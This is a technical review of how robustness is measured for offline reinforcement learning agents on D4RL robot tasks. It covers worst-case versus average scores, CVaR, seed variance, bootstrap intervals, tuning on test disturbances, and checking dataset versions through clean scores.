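| Element | Before fine-tuning | RIQL continued online | PEX | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Action | 68.4 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 103.1 |
| Reward | 66.1 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Next state | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |

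RPEX scores much higher than the offline agent when actions or rewards are corrupted. With corrupted states, it mainly prevents the collapse that the other two methods suffer, and on Walker2d and Hopper fine-tuning leaves the agent slightly worse than before. When He and colleagues started from ordinary IQL instead, RPEX ended above the offline score on all three robots under state corruption, though by only about a point on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

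The offline starting scores also vary widely under the shared protocol. For RIQL on Hopper with random state corruption, He and colleagues reported a starting score of 78.3, while Yang and colleagues reported 62.4, the sharpness-aware study 44.1 and Xu and colleagues 34.0. All four used medium-replay data with 30 per cent corruption. The trajectory format may have lowered Xu and colleagues' score, but the other three studies all corrupted separate transitions, and their scores still differ by up to 34 points. Longer training does not explain the ranking either, since He and colleagues trained their agent for two million steps and Yang and colleagues trained theirs for three million.

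*Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh et al., 2026) reports ordinary scores on D4RL but tests corruption on two tasks from OGBench, a newer benchmark. The test changes the data-collection rule so that 20, 30 or 40 per cent of actions are random. Drift Q-Learning, which generates an action in a single pass through the network, did best at every level on a task with a robot arm and a cube. In a large ant maze, ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, led at 20 and 30 per cent, and Drift Q-Learning led at 40. The changed rule implies that the simulator carried out the random actions. If so, every record is still accurate, and the test measures how well an agent learns from erratic behaviour. The action corruption in the D4RL studies instead pairs each false action with the outcome of the action that was taken.

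## Should a study report the average, the worst case or the whole curve?

A study should report an average, a worst case and, if possible, a curve over perturbation sizes, because the same agents can rank differently on each. In the table, Sₖ is an agent's average score under disturbance k, S(ε) is its average score at perturbation size ε, and S(0) is its clean score.

| Summary | Formula | Question |
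|---|---|---|
| Mean under random disturbance | average return over episodes with randomly drawn disturbances | What score can we expect under ordinary noise? |
| Mean over attacks | (S₁ + … + S_K) / K | What can we expect if all K attacks are equally likely? |
| Worst case over attacks | the smallest of S₁, …, S_K | What can we expect if an attacker picks the most harmful of the K attacks? |
| Retained share | Sₖ / S(0) | How much of its normal performance does the agent keep? |
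| Area under the curve | average of S(ε) from ε = 0 to the largest size | How well does the agent do over a range of sizes? |
| Halving size | smallest ε at which S(ε) ≤ S(0)/2 | How large a disturbance can the agent take? |
| Low quantile | the return that a share α of episodes do not exceed | How bad is an unlucky episode? |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | average return of the worst share α of episodes | How bad are the unlucky episodes on average? |

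### When the average and the worst case disagree

Nguyen and colleagues' Walker2d results show how much the choice matters. The next table summarises the scores under Gaussian noise and the three deliberate attacks.

| Agent | Clean | Mean over all four | Worst case | Most harmful attack | Share kept in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 73.5 | 58.7 | 43.7 | minimum-Q | 59% |
| CQL | 55.8 | 37.1 | 13.8 | robust critic | 25% |
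| BCQ | 49.8 | 30.9 | 16.1 | robust critic | 32% |

CQL scores 6 points higher than BCQ on average but 2 points lower in the worst case. The 2-point gap is small enough that new training runs might reverse it, but even a tie in the worst case would undercut the conclusion that CQL is more robust.

Most of CQL's lead over BCQ in average score comes from the minimum-Q attack, under which CQL scores 36.7 and BCQ 17.2. Without that attack, the lead shrinks from 6.1 points to 1.7. CQL's distorted critic probably misdirected the attack. A mean over attacks can therefore raise an agent's score for reasons that have little to do with its policy. Adding a weak attack to the set also raises the mean but leaves the minimum unchanged.

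A different attack does the most harm to TD3+BC, so researchers must find the worst case for each agent separately. Using only the robust critic attack would have overstated TD3+BC's worst-case score by 4.5 points, and using only the minimum-Q attack would have overstated CQL's by 23. The most harmful attack also varies with the robot and dataset. In the appendix results for undefended TD3+BC, it is the minimum-Q attack in five of the nine tasks and the robust critic attack in the other four.

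A defence can also change which attack is most harmful. The actor defence helped TD3+BC against the minimum-Q attack but not against the robust critic attack, which then became the most harmful. The worst-case score, averaged over the nine tasks, therefore rose by only about 3 points.

### When a ratio misleads

In the Hopper tests by Ayabe and colleagues, adversarial motor faults cut IQL's return from 1631 to 421 and TD3+BC's from 3597 to 424. The two agents ended with almost the same return, but IQL looks more than twice as robust when measured by the share of return retained, at 26 per cent against 12 per cent, mainly because TD3+BC started higher.

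The share of performance an agent keeps also depends on whether it is calculated from raw returns or normalized scores, most of all when the perturbed return is small and the random return is far from zero. On HalfCheetah, IQL's return fell from 9316 to 313, so it kept 3.4 per cent of its raw return but 6.2 per cent of its normalized score.

The ratio of perturbed to unperturbed return is meaningless when returns are negative. If one agent drops from 4000 to −1000 and another from 5000 to −1000, their ratios are −25 and −20 per cent. The second agent appears to have kept more of its return, although it lost more and ended at the same value.

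A very low clean score causes the opposite problem. In the RORL study by Yang and colleagues, SAC-10 never learned the Hopper task and had a clean score of 0.8. Under the gradient version of the minimum-Q attack, it averaged 1.36, or 170 per cent of its clean score.

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) found the same effect with online agents in *RoAd-RL*. Their software divides the area under the attacked curve by the area for a clean run, so a value of 1 means no loss. A weak PPO agent in a moon-landing game scored 1.28, 1.43 and 1.47 under three gradient-based attacks. They warn that this "should not be interpreted as genuine robustness", because small perturbations sometimes happened to help the poorly trained agent, while larger ones made its performance collapse.

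An attacker can always leave the observation unchanged, so the true worst-case score can't exceed the clean score. If the ratio of attacked to clean score is clearly above 1, the attack failed to find the worst case.

Ratios are still useful for comparing losses across tasks with different scales, as long as the study also gives the clean scores. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* measures robustness by the percentage loss but also lists clean scores, so readers can convert the losses back into scores.

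### What a curve adds

A curve shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some size. Yang and colleagues summarise their curves with two averages over N increasing perturbation sizes, where Rᵢ is the normalized score at the i-th size:

- robust score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N
- weighted robust score = 2 / [N(N + 1)] × (1 × R₁ + 2 × R₂ + … + N × R_N)

With seven sizes, the first formula gives each a weight of 14 per cent, while the second gives the smallest 3.6 per cent and the largest 25 per cent. Yang and colleagues introduced the weighted version because large disturbances often matter more in practice. However, small sensor errors are usually more common than large ones, so a study of ordinary noise could just as reasonably give the smaller sizes more weight.

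The weights can change both the ranking and the size of a lead. Under uniform noise on HalfCheetah, EDAC beats RORL by 59.2 to 58.6 on the robust score, but RORL beats EDAC by 57.4 to 57.0 on the weighted version. Under the sampled action-difference attack on Walker2d, weighting increases RORL's lead over EDAC from 23 points to 36.

A plain average of the scores approximates the area under the curve only when the perturbation sizes are evenly spaced. Mohan and colleagues test at 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. If we join these points with straight lines and compute the area, the five scores get weights of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 25 per cent, whereas a plain average gives each 20 per cent.

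Different curves can also have the same area. Suppose one agent scores 60 at every size up to 0.3, while another scores 100 up to 0.18 and zero beyond it. Both average 60 over the range, but their halving sizes differ, because the second agent loses half its score at 0.18 and the first never does.

In Yang and Xu's tests on Walker2d with medium-replay data, Gaussian noise of 0.10 cut TD3+BC's score from 84.7 to 40.7, so its halving size was slightly below 0.10. RORL still scored 89.4 at 0.15, the largest size tested, so we know only that its halving size is above 0.15. The halving size is relative to the clean score, so a weak agent can have a large one.

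The worst case can be a curve as well. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) varies two physical parameters, such as body mass and surface friction, on a square grid with the normal physics at its centre. For each distance ρ from the centre, counted in grid steps, it reports

ρ-robustness = the lowest average return among all environments at distance ρ

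A ring at distance ρ contains 8ρ environments, so there are 8 at distance 1 and 24 at distance 3. With few test episodes, the minimum tends to drop as distance increases, partly because it is the lowest of a larger number of noisy averages.

This curve can also rise, because each ring contains different environments. With observation attacks, the true worst case cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger ball contains every reading in a smaller one. If a measured attack curve rises, either the search was too weak or the average includes too few episodes.

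### Bad episodes

All the summaries so far start from an average over episodes, which can hide two very different outcomes. For example, TD3+BC's Hopper returns under random motor faults are roughly consistent with about half the episodes ending in an early fall and the rest running normally. If each fall gives a return of 424, the CVaR for the worst 10 per cent is also 424. The share of episodes that end in a fall is probably the most informative number in this case.

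CVaR is more sensitive than a quantile to how bad the worst episodes are. Suppose two agents each run 100 episodes, and the tenth-worst return is 1000 for both. The nine worse episodes each return 950 for one agent and 50 for the other. Both agents have a 10 per cent quantile of 1000, but their CVaRs are 955 and 145.

The average and the CVaR can favour different agents. In a driving test in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), D4PG learned to accelerate at full power and ignored rare penalties. It had the highest average return and the lowest CVaR. The study's method, which learns the whole distribution of returns, kept the car below the speed threshold and had the highest CVaR.

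The mean and CVaR agreed more often on modified D4RL tasks. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) added random penalties for robot damage caused by high speeds or unnatural gaits, and reported the mean and the CVaR for the worst 10 per cent. The version of its algorithm that maximised the mean also did well on CVaR, but the version that maximised CVaR achieved a better CVaR on only about half of the datasets. The study suggests that the two measures are highly correlated on these data, and that training for CVaR can be unstable because its estimates vary more than those of the mean.

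CVaR also needs many test episodes. At the 10 per cent level, it would be based on a single episode with the ten per test that Yang and colleagues use, but would average 100 episodes with the 1,000 that Ayabe and colleagues use.

### The order of operations

"Worst case" can refer to several different numbers, depending on when the researchers take the minimum. Suppose that they train two agents with the same algorithm and test each against two attacks:

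| Training run | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 |

- The minimum of the means is 45. Each attack averages 45 over the two runs, so the lower average is also 45.
- The mean of the minima is 25. The most harmful attack lowers the first run to 20 and the second to 30.
- The worst single episode could be lower still, because each entry in the table is itself an average over episodes.

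The minimum of the means applies when an attacker must choose a single attack to use on every agent trained with the algorithm. The mean of the minima, which is never higher, applies when the attacker can examine the particular agent in use. This is usually the more realistic assumption for a white-box attack.

Nguyen and colleagues' TD3+BC results give a real example, with tasks in place of training runs. If we average the scores under each attack over the nine tasks, the lowest average is 40.2. If we take the score under the most harmful attack in each task and then average, we get 35.2. Choosing the most harmful attack for each seed too could lower that figure but not raise it, and would require the scores of individual runs.

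The type of average can even change which attack looks strongest. TD3+BC has an interquartile mean score of 32 under the robust critic attack and 37 under the minimum-Q attack, but the ordinary mean reverses the order, at 43.8 and 40.2 respectively. The robust critic attack hardly harmed the Hopper and Walker2d agents trained on expert data, and the interquartile mean leaves out most of those high scores. It also leaves out the lowest quarter of scores, which makes it a steady measure of typical performance but a poor way to look for failures.

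*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) runs each policy for 30 episodes at each of K settings of the physics and averages the returns at each setting to get R₁, …, R_K. The worst-case performance is the smallest of these averages, and the average performance is their mean. The worst case is therefore an average over 30 episodes, not the return of the worst single episode. Ayabe and colleagues' adversarial results also average over episodes. On HalfCheetah, TD3+BC averaged 1227 under the most harmful fault with a standard deviation of 999, so some episodes must have had returns far below the reported worst case.

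The order matters for CVaR as well. On MuJoCo tasks with added randomness, *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) tests each policy for 20 episodes at each of the last ten training iterations. It averages the worst two of the 20, then averages the results over iterations and five seeds. Pooling all 1,000 episodes and averaging the worst 100 could give a much lower figure. If four seeds always scored 90 and the fifth always scored 10, the study's method would give 74, while the pooled CVaR would be 10. The pooled figure reflects the risk of training an agent that fails, whereas the study's method describes a typical agent's bad episodes.

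The lowest of several measured scores also tends to be low partly by chance. Researchers can avoid most of this bias by choosing the most harmful disturbance with one set of episodes and scoring the agent on new ones. Ayabe and colleagues do this in their motor-fault tests, where they run the final test separately from the search.

### The case for each

A worst-case score is the natural choice when someone may attack the agent on purpose, because a competent attacker has no reason to use weaker methods. It also suits tasks in which one failure is so serious that many good episodes can't make up for it. Researchers can also use it without knowing how often each disturbance occurs. In *RRLS*, which presents six robot-control tasks for comparing robust methods, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) define robust reinforcement learning as learning policies with the best worst-case performance,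 and call it crucial for deployment in uncertain real-world conditions.

Averages can miss the failures that matter most in such settings. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports both average and worst-case returns. When the motors were disturbed, its non-robust baseline did well on average, but its performance dropped drastically in the worst case.

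The argument for reporting the average is that ordinary sensor noise isn't aimed at the agent's weaknesses. The worst reading in a large perturbation ball may never come from a working sensor, and an agent built to withstand it may give up performance for no practical benefit. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the realism of worst-case physics depends strongly on how researchers define the set of possible models. It also warns that overly aggressive attacks can make a task effectively unsolvable, leaving an agent in training with nothing to learn from.

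A test that is too severe has a similar problem, because good and bad agents score about the same on it. Under adversarial motor faults on the Hopper, the six expert-trained and online agents that Ayabe and colleagues tested all had returns between 282 and 487, a spread of about 6 normalized points. Under random faults, the same agents' returns ranged from 1290 to 2706, a spread of 44 points.

The choice between two agents can depend on how common the worst disturbance is. On HalfCheetah, TD3+BC trained on expert data returned 9034 under random faults and 1227 under adversarial ones, compared with 6579 and 5985 for the online PPO agent. Suppose that a share p of faulty episodes involve the worst fault for the agent in question, and that the rest involve random faults. The expected returns are equal when

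9034(1 − p) + 1227p = 6579(1 − p) + 5985p

which gives p = 0.34. TD3+BC therefore has the higher expected return unless the worst fault makes up more than about a third of the cases. An owner who would lose the robot in a single bad fall might still choose PPO at a much lower share.

The mean over several attacks is the hardest summary to justify, because it doesn't describe a situation an agent is likely to face. Ordinary sensor errors don't follow a critic's gradient, and an attacker with all the methods available would use the best one. The mean can still show whether a defence helps against a variety of attacks.

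### A small set of figures

Studies that change the physics already tend to report both kinds of score. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024), for example, has separate tables for the worst and the average score over a grid of environments, and a third for the worst case when changes over time are limited. A D4RL study could cover both sides with these figures for each agent:

- the clean score, with the reference returns needed to convert it to a raw return
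- the mean score under random disturbance at a stated size, together with the CVaR for the worst 10 per cent of episodes or the share of episodes that end in a fall
- the lowest mean score over a named set of attacks, chosen separately for each training run, with the name of the most harmful attack
- the curves for random disturbance and for the most harmful attack, starting at ε = 0

Readers can calculate retained shares, areas and halving sizes from these figures. Existing software computes most of them. The package by Mohan and colleagues includes the mean, the median, CVaR, a worst percentile, the rate at which episodes end early and the area under the curve. However, their own comparison of attacks and defences reports only the normalized area, which doesn't show the perturbation size at which an agent failed or how bad its worst episodes were.

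## How certain are the numbers, and how was the agent chosen?

Robustness scores on D4RL usually come from four or five training runs. If an attack makes the agents from some runs fail but barely affects others, two methods can differ by 20 points by chance. A score can also be too high because the researchers tried several settings in the simulator and published the best, which a learner with only a fixed dataset could not do.

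### Four sources of variation

- **Training seeds.** A seed sets the random numbers for one training run, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the records. Two seeds can produce quite different policies from the same data.
- **Test episodes.** The robot starts each episode in a slightly different pose, and any random noise differs too.
- **Checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved at some point in training. Scores can rise and fall from one checkpoint to the next.
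- **The attack.** A random search draws new candidate readings at every step, and the robust critic attack trains a network with random numbers of its own.

More episodes reduce only part of this variation. Suppose an experimenter trains n agents and tests each for m episodes. The variance of the overall average is

S²/n + E²/(n × m)

where S is the standard deviation between the agents' true averages and E is the standard deviation between episodes of one agent. If both are 30 points, five agents with ten episodes each give a standard error (the typical error of the average) of 14.1 points. A hundred times as many episodes reduce it only to 13.4, while 20 agents with ten episodes each reduce it to 7.0.

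A very small error figure may therefore reflect only variation between episodes. *CleanDiffuser* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) lists a clean score of 101.6 ± 0.0 for Diffusion Q-learning on Hopper with medium-replay data. The ± figure is the standard error over 150 episodes, so it doesn't show how much a newly trained agent's score might differ. That difference can be large even without a disturbance. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025), five TD3+BC training runs on the same type of data averaged 51.1, with a standard deviation of 24.0 between runs.

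Attacks can widen the spread further. Nguyen and colleagues trained five TD3+BC agents on Hopper's medium-expert data, and the next table shows how much those agents differed under each disturbance.

| Disturbance | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 111.8 | 0.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 110.3 | 1.5 |
| Action-difference attack | 92.4 | 8.4 |
| Minimum-Q attack | 24.9 | 9.6 |
| Robust critic attack | 54.2 | 44.5 |

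The agents score nearly the same in a clean environment but very differently under the robust critic attack. Some agents may be more robust than others, or the attack may have failed against some of them, since it trains a new critic for each agent. Training several attack critics against each agent would distinguish between these explanations. If an agent's score varied widely between critics, the attack would be the main source of the spread.

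The choice of checkpoint can even change a ranking. In a separate imitation-learning test, Dong and colleagues report success rates for both the last checkpoint and the best of the last ten. Over 12 tasks, one version of DiffusionBC, a diffusion method, averages 73 per cent with the last checkpoint, compared with 66 per cent for LSTM-GMM, an older method based on a recurrent network. With the best checkpoint, LSTM-GMM leads by 84 per cent to 81.

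Part of such a rise is luck. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50 per cent and each gets 50 test episodes, the best will score about 61 per cent on average. Averaging several checkpoints, as Yang and Xu did in their DMBP tests, avoids this bias. However, checkpoints from a single run share most of their training, so five checkpoints cannot replace five seeds.

### What "plus or minus" means

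| Results | Based on | Spread shown |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, clean scores | 4 seeds | one standard deviation |
| Yang and colleagues, attack curves | 4 seeds, 10 episodes each | half a standard deviation |
| Yang and colleagues, robust scores | the same tests | none |
| Nguyen and colleagues, single tasks | 5 seeds | one standard deviation |
| Nguyen and colleagues, combined scores | 5 seeds per task | 95 per cent interval |
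| Ada and colleagues, main results | 5 seeds | one standard deviation |
| Dong and colleagues, offline reinforcement learning | 150 episodes | one standard error |

The standard deviation measures how much single runs differ, and adding runs does not systematically shrink it. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With four seeds, it is half the standard deviation, which is what Yang and colleagues shade around RORL's curves. A 95 per cent interval would be about 3.2 times as wide, partly because four runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

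Yang and colleagues also smooth these curves with a moving average over three perturbation sizes. Suppose an agent scores 90, 90, 90, 30 and 30 at five successive sizes. Smoothing turns the middle three values into 90, 70 and 50, so a sudden drop looks like a gradual decline. It also hides some of the random variation between neighbouring points.

The robust scores have no error figures, but the clean results give some idea of the uncertainty. On Walker2d with medium data, SAC-10 scored 46.7 with a standard deviation of 45.3, so some of its four runs must have learned to walk well while others failed. Its robust score of 48.2 under uniform noise therefore averages working and failed agents and is not typical of either. EDAC with ten critics was steadier, scoring 87.6 with a standard deviation of 11.0, which gives a standard error of 5.5 points. RORL's lead of 23 points over EDAC under the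 sampled action-difference attack is large by comparison, if the attack did not greatly increase the spread. Its leads of 3 to 5 points on HalfCheetah are harder to judge without error figures for the attacked scores.

In the tables by Nguyen and colleagues, the meaning of the listed spread changes again in the rows that average the three robots. Under the robust critic attack with medium-expert data, undefended TD3+BC averages 41.1 with a listed spread of 26.8. That spread is the average of the three robots' standard deviations (28.1, 44.5 and 7.9), not the uncertainty of the 41.1, whose standard error is only about 7.9.

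Unlike the other two robustness studies, Ada and colleagues test whether differences could be due to chance. They use Welch's t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with its standard error and allows the groups to have different spreads. In one maze test, FORL scored 66.5 with a standard deviation of 18.2, and the policy with a forecast alone scored 53.4 with a standard deviation of 14.6. The gap of 13.1 is only 1.3 standard errors, so they print both scores in bold as joint best.

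Their methods also share the same trained policies. If each seed has its own policy, they could compare the methods within each seed by subtracting one score from the other. This would remove the variation due to the policies and might reveal smaller differences. Welch's test treats the two groups as independent, so it cannot use this pairing.

### One comparison worked through

On Hopper with medium-expert data, Nguyen and colleagues report that their critic defence raised TD3+BC's score under the robust critic attack from 54.2 to 62.7. The standard deviations are 44.5 without the defence and 39.2 with it, each over five seeds.

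1. The gap is 62.7 − 54.2 = 8.5 points.
2. Its standard error is √(44.5²/5 + 39.2²/5) = 26.5 points.
3. The gap is therefore about a third of its standard error.
4. A 95 per cent interval by Welch's method runs from about −53 to +70 points.

The result is compatible with the defence helping a great deal, doing nothing or doing serious harm. Detecting a true gain of 8.5 points four times out of five would take about 380 runs of each version. Nguyen and colleagues measured training times of 3.05 hours per run for plain TD3+BC and 5.56 hours with the critic defence, so these runs would take about 3,300 hours in total. Combining the three robots helps only a little, giving an average gain of 10.6 points with a standard error of about 10.

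Five seeds can be enough when the spread is small. On HalfCheetah with medium-expert data, the actor defence lowered the clean score from 91.9 to 66.9, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 7.4. The standard error of this 25-point gap is 4.3 points. So the evidence that the actor defence lowers the clean score on this task is much stronger than the evidence that the critic defence protects the Hopper.

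### The interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposes tools for drawing conclusions from a few runs, including the interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap interval.

With only a few runs, dropping the lowest and highest quarters can require rounding. Suppose five runs score 11, 17, 40, 95 and 108. Their mean is 54.2, and their standard deviation is close to the 44.5 in the Hopper example. A quarter of five is 1.25, which common software rounds down to one, so it drops one run at each end. The interquartile mean is then (17 + 40 + 95)/3 = 50.7. It is less sensitive to a single extreme run than the ordinary mean, and it uses more of the data than the median, which here is just the middle score, 40.

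A bootstrap interval estimates how much a summary would change if someone repeated the experiment:

1. Draw five scores at random from the five observed ones, allowing repeats. One draw might be 11, 17, 17, 40 and 95.
2. Compute the summary for this draw. The ordinary mean would be 36.
3. Repeat thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

The stratified version draws runs separately within each task, so every task keeps its original number of runs. The method does not require the scores to follow a bell curve, so it suits agents that either fall or keep running.

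The bootstrap cannot make up for missing runs, however. Resampling five scores can produce only 126 different samples, and none can contain a result worse than the worst observed run. For the mean of five runs on one task, the bootstrap interval is typically a little under two thirds as wide as the usual t-distribution interval, so it tends to be too narrow. Agarwal and colleagues therefore apply the bootstrap to many tasks together, which gives more runs in total.

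Nguyen and colleagues use the interquartile mean and show 95 per cent intervals for their combined scores, but they do not explain how they calculated the intervals. Their overall comparison of defences averages over both tasks and attacks, and the same five agents per task are tested under every attack. Treating an agent's scores under different attacks as independent runs would make the intervals too narrow. Resampling whole agents, with each agent's scores kept together, would avoid this.

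### Tuning on the test disturbance

Every defence has settings, such as the size of the perturbations in training or the weight of a smoothness penalty. Finding the setting that works best under an attack requires running the candidate agents in the environment while attacking them. An offline learner has no environment to run them in, and may not know which disturbance will come. The score of a defence tuned on its own test therefore shows what it can achieve with information that an offline user lacks, so the user should not expect the same result.

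Yang and colleagues trained RORL with much larger perturbations for its attack tests than for its clean benchmark scores. On HalfCheetah with medium data, for example, the perturbation size for policy smoothing was 0.05 for the attack tests and 0.001 for the clean benchmark. RORL's published clean and attacked scores therefore come from different agents, and a single agent may not achieve both.

For the attack tests, Yang and colleagues chose separate sizes for the policy, the critic and the out-of-distribution term from 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, which allows up to 64 combinations. They say they used the larger sizes to handle large adversarial noise, but they don't say which test results they used to choose between the sizes. EDAC was run with a single default weight for its diversity term, so it did not have the same chance to be tuned to the attacks.

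Nguyen and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 for each defence and reported the best results. They do not say whether "best" refers to clean or attacked scores, or whether they chose a weight for each task separately. This matters a great deal when scores are noisy, as in the Hopper example, where the average of five defended runs has a standard error of 17.5 points. The highest of five equally good and independent averages lies, on average, about 1.16 standard errors, or 20 points, above their true value. If they chose the Hopper weight by its score under this attack, five useless weights would typically have produced a larger apparent gain than the 8.5 points they found. Choosing a weight by its average over all tasks and attacks would cause a much smaller bias. Retraining the chosen version with new seeds would remove the bias from lucky runs, although the choice of weight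 would still depend on the test disturbance.

The tuning in the FORL study favours a competitor, the DMBP denoiser. DMBP needs an assumed noise scale, which determines how many denoising steps it takes. Ada and colleagues ran it at test time with scales of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.5 in the mazes and 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.25 in the kitchen. They reported the best result for each environment, which came at 0.15 in the medium Maze2D task, 0.25 in the large one, 0.5 in the small AntMaze and 0.05 in the kitchen. A real user could not have known these values in advance. Even with this advantage, DMBP added little to the forecast, so poor tuning of this setting is unlikely to explain FORL's lead.

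### Counting the online tests

Researchers can also treat tuning as part of the method and report how much testing it took. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) proposed reporting an algorithm's expected score as a function of its online evaluation budget, which is the number of trained policies a user can try before choosing one.

Suppose an algorithm scores 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, depending on its settings. A user who picks one setting at random gets 60 on average. Keeping the better of two random picks, which may repeat, raises the average to 76, and keeping the best of five raises it to 92. A rival that scores 70 with any settings is therefore the better choice only for a user who tries just one. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that behaviour cloning often did better than more elaborate offline algorithms when only a few settings could be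 tried.

Their calculation assumes that each test reveals a policy's true average score. Jackson and colleagues drop this assumption and count single episodes. They also define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each setting, which stays the same for every dataset. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Draw settings at random from the range and train 20 policies.
2. Test every policy for many episodes and store the returns.
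3. Pick eight of the 20 policies at random and simulate a user who tries them out one episode at a time. A standard rule, the upper confidence bound, decides which policy to try next. It favours policies that have done well or that have had few tries.
4. After each episode, note the true average score of the policy that currently looks best.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 500 times, and plot the average against the number of episodes.

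They compared ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets in this way. None did well on all of them. ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, was best at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL was on four. Outside the walking tasks, the three algorithms that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth and failed to beat behaviour cloning. They note that most earlier papers report something close to the score after unlimited tuning.

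The intervals around these curves reflect variation among the 500 simulated users, and simulating more users would easily narrow them. But all 500 draw from the same 20 policies, so the intervals do not fully reflect how the curves might change with 20 new policies.

More testing sometimes led to a worse choice of policy. On Hopper with medium data, some ReBRAC policies, which Jackson and colleagues call "distractor policies", had a lower average score than others but a higher score in their best episode. Suppose one policy always scores 100, while several others score 104 half the time and 60 otherwise, an average of 82. A user who tries the steady policy and one erratic policy for a single episode each will prefer the erratic one half the time. If the user tries three erratic policies, at least one will outscore the steady policy 87.5 per cent of the time.

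Choosing an agent for robustness probably requires more episodes than choosing one for performance without disturbances, because disturbances can make returns more erratic, as random motor faults did for TD3+BC on Hopper. A few lucky episodes could then easily make an agent look more robust than it is.

The RORL, FORL and Nguyen studies do not plot their scores against an evaluation budget, although all three appeared after Kurenkov and Kolesnikov proposed doing so. They have adopted the statistical tools more readily than the practice of reporting how much tuning was done. They also cover a narrower range of tasks than the nine datasets that Jackson and colleagues recommend, which include three walking tasks, three robot-hand tasks, a kitchen and two mazes. RORL's attack tests and Nguyen and colleagues' tests use only walking robots, while FORL's D4RL tests use only mazes and a kitchen.

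A robustness study using the bandit procedure would also have to specify whether the simulated user tries out policies with or without the disturbance. Trying them in clean episodes and then scoring the chosen policy under attack would represent a user who cannot foresee the attack. Trying them under the same attack would show how much foreseeing it helps, but the budget should then include the attacker's use of the environment. The robust critic attack, for example, needs 10,000 steps for each agent. For eight candidate policies, that is 80 full episodes before the user has tried any of them under attack.

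## When can robustness results from two papers be compared?

Robustness results from two papers can be compared when the agents, data and perturbations are similar enough that any remaining differences are small relative to the effect in question. Shared task names do not guarantee this. The quickest check is to compare the clean scores, which are the agents' scores without perturbation. If the same algorithm, apparently trained on the same dataset, has clean scores 60 points apart in the two papers, the perturbations were applied to different agents.

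### The clean score as a first check

Nguyen and colleagues report clean scores of 22.4 on Walker2d and 32.0 on Hopper for TD3+BC trained on medium-replay data. They do not name the dataset version, and D4RL's walking datasets have three versions (v0, v1 and v2). Fujimoto and Gu, who proposed TD3+BC, published scores for both v0 and v2. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) ran TD3+BC again on v2 in *CORL*, a library of reimplemented offline algorithms.

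| Robot and dataset | Fujimoto and Gu, v0 | Fujimoto and Gu, v2 | Tarasov and colleagues, v2 | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 25.2 | 81.8 | 85.6 | 22.4 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 31.4 | 60.9 | 64.4 | 32.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 43.3 | 44.6 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 101.1 | 110.1 | 110.0 | 79.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.2 | 98.0 | 101.2 | 111.8 |
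| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 97.9 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| Walker2d, expert | 105.7 | 110.2 | – | 104.7 |
| Hopper, expert | 112.2 | 107.8 | – | 112.3 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 105.7 | 96.7 | – | 102.7 |

The scores in the last column are closer to Fujimoto and Gu's v0 figures than to their v2 figures in eight of the nine rows. The average gap is 4 points from v0 and 17 from v2. Judging by these scores, Nguyen and colleagues probably used v0 data. Their short training of 500,000 steps is less likely to explain the gap from v2, because Fujimoto and Gu found that TD3+BC converges within 100,000 steps on many D4RL tasks.

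Walker2d's medium-replay data are the most useful for this check because the two versions differ by 57 points. The standard deviation between runs is 5.5 points, so two five-seed averages of the same algorithm on the same version should rarely differ by more than about 7. On Hopper, the versions differ by only 30 points, and chance alone can produce a gap of 24. On HalfCheetah, the versions are almost indistinguishable.

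The same check suggests that Yang and Xu, who tested the DMBP denoiser, used v2. Their TD3+BC agents scored 84.7 on Walker2d with medium-replay data and 95.8 on HalfCheetah with expert data. Both papers report attacks on TD3+BC on Walker2d medium-replay, but Yang and Xu's agent walks well, while the other paper's agent scores so low before any attack that its score has little room to fall.

Comparing a paper's scores with those of TD3+BC does not always show which dataset version the paper used. In the physics tests by Panaganti and colleagues, the robust agent RFQI scored 93 on a Hopper with altered damping after training on medium data. TD3+BC scores 99.5 on the v0 version of that dataset and 59.3 on v2, which suggests that they used v0. But RFQI scored 47 on an altered HalfCheetah, which is closer to TD3+BC's score on v2 (48.3) than on v0 (42.8). Because RFQI is a different algorithm,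 neither score is conclusive.

### How the dataset versions differ

TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists the number of episodes in each version. The next table gives the Hopper counts beside Fujimoto and Gu's scores for TD3+BC.

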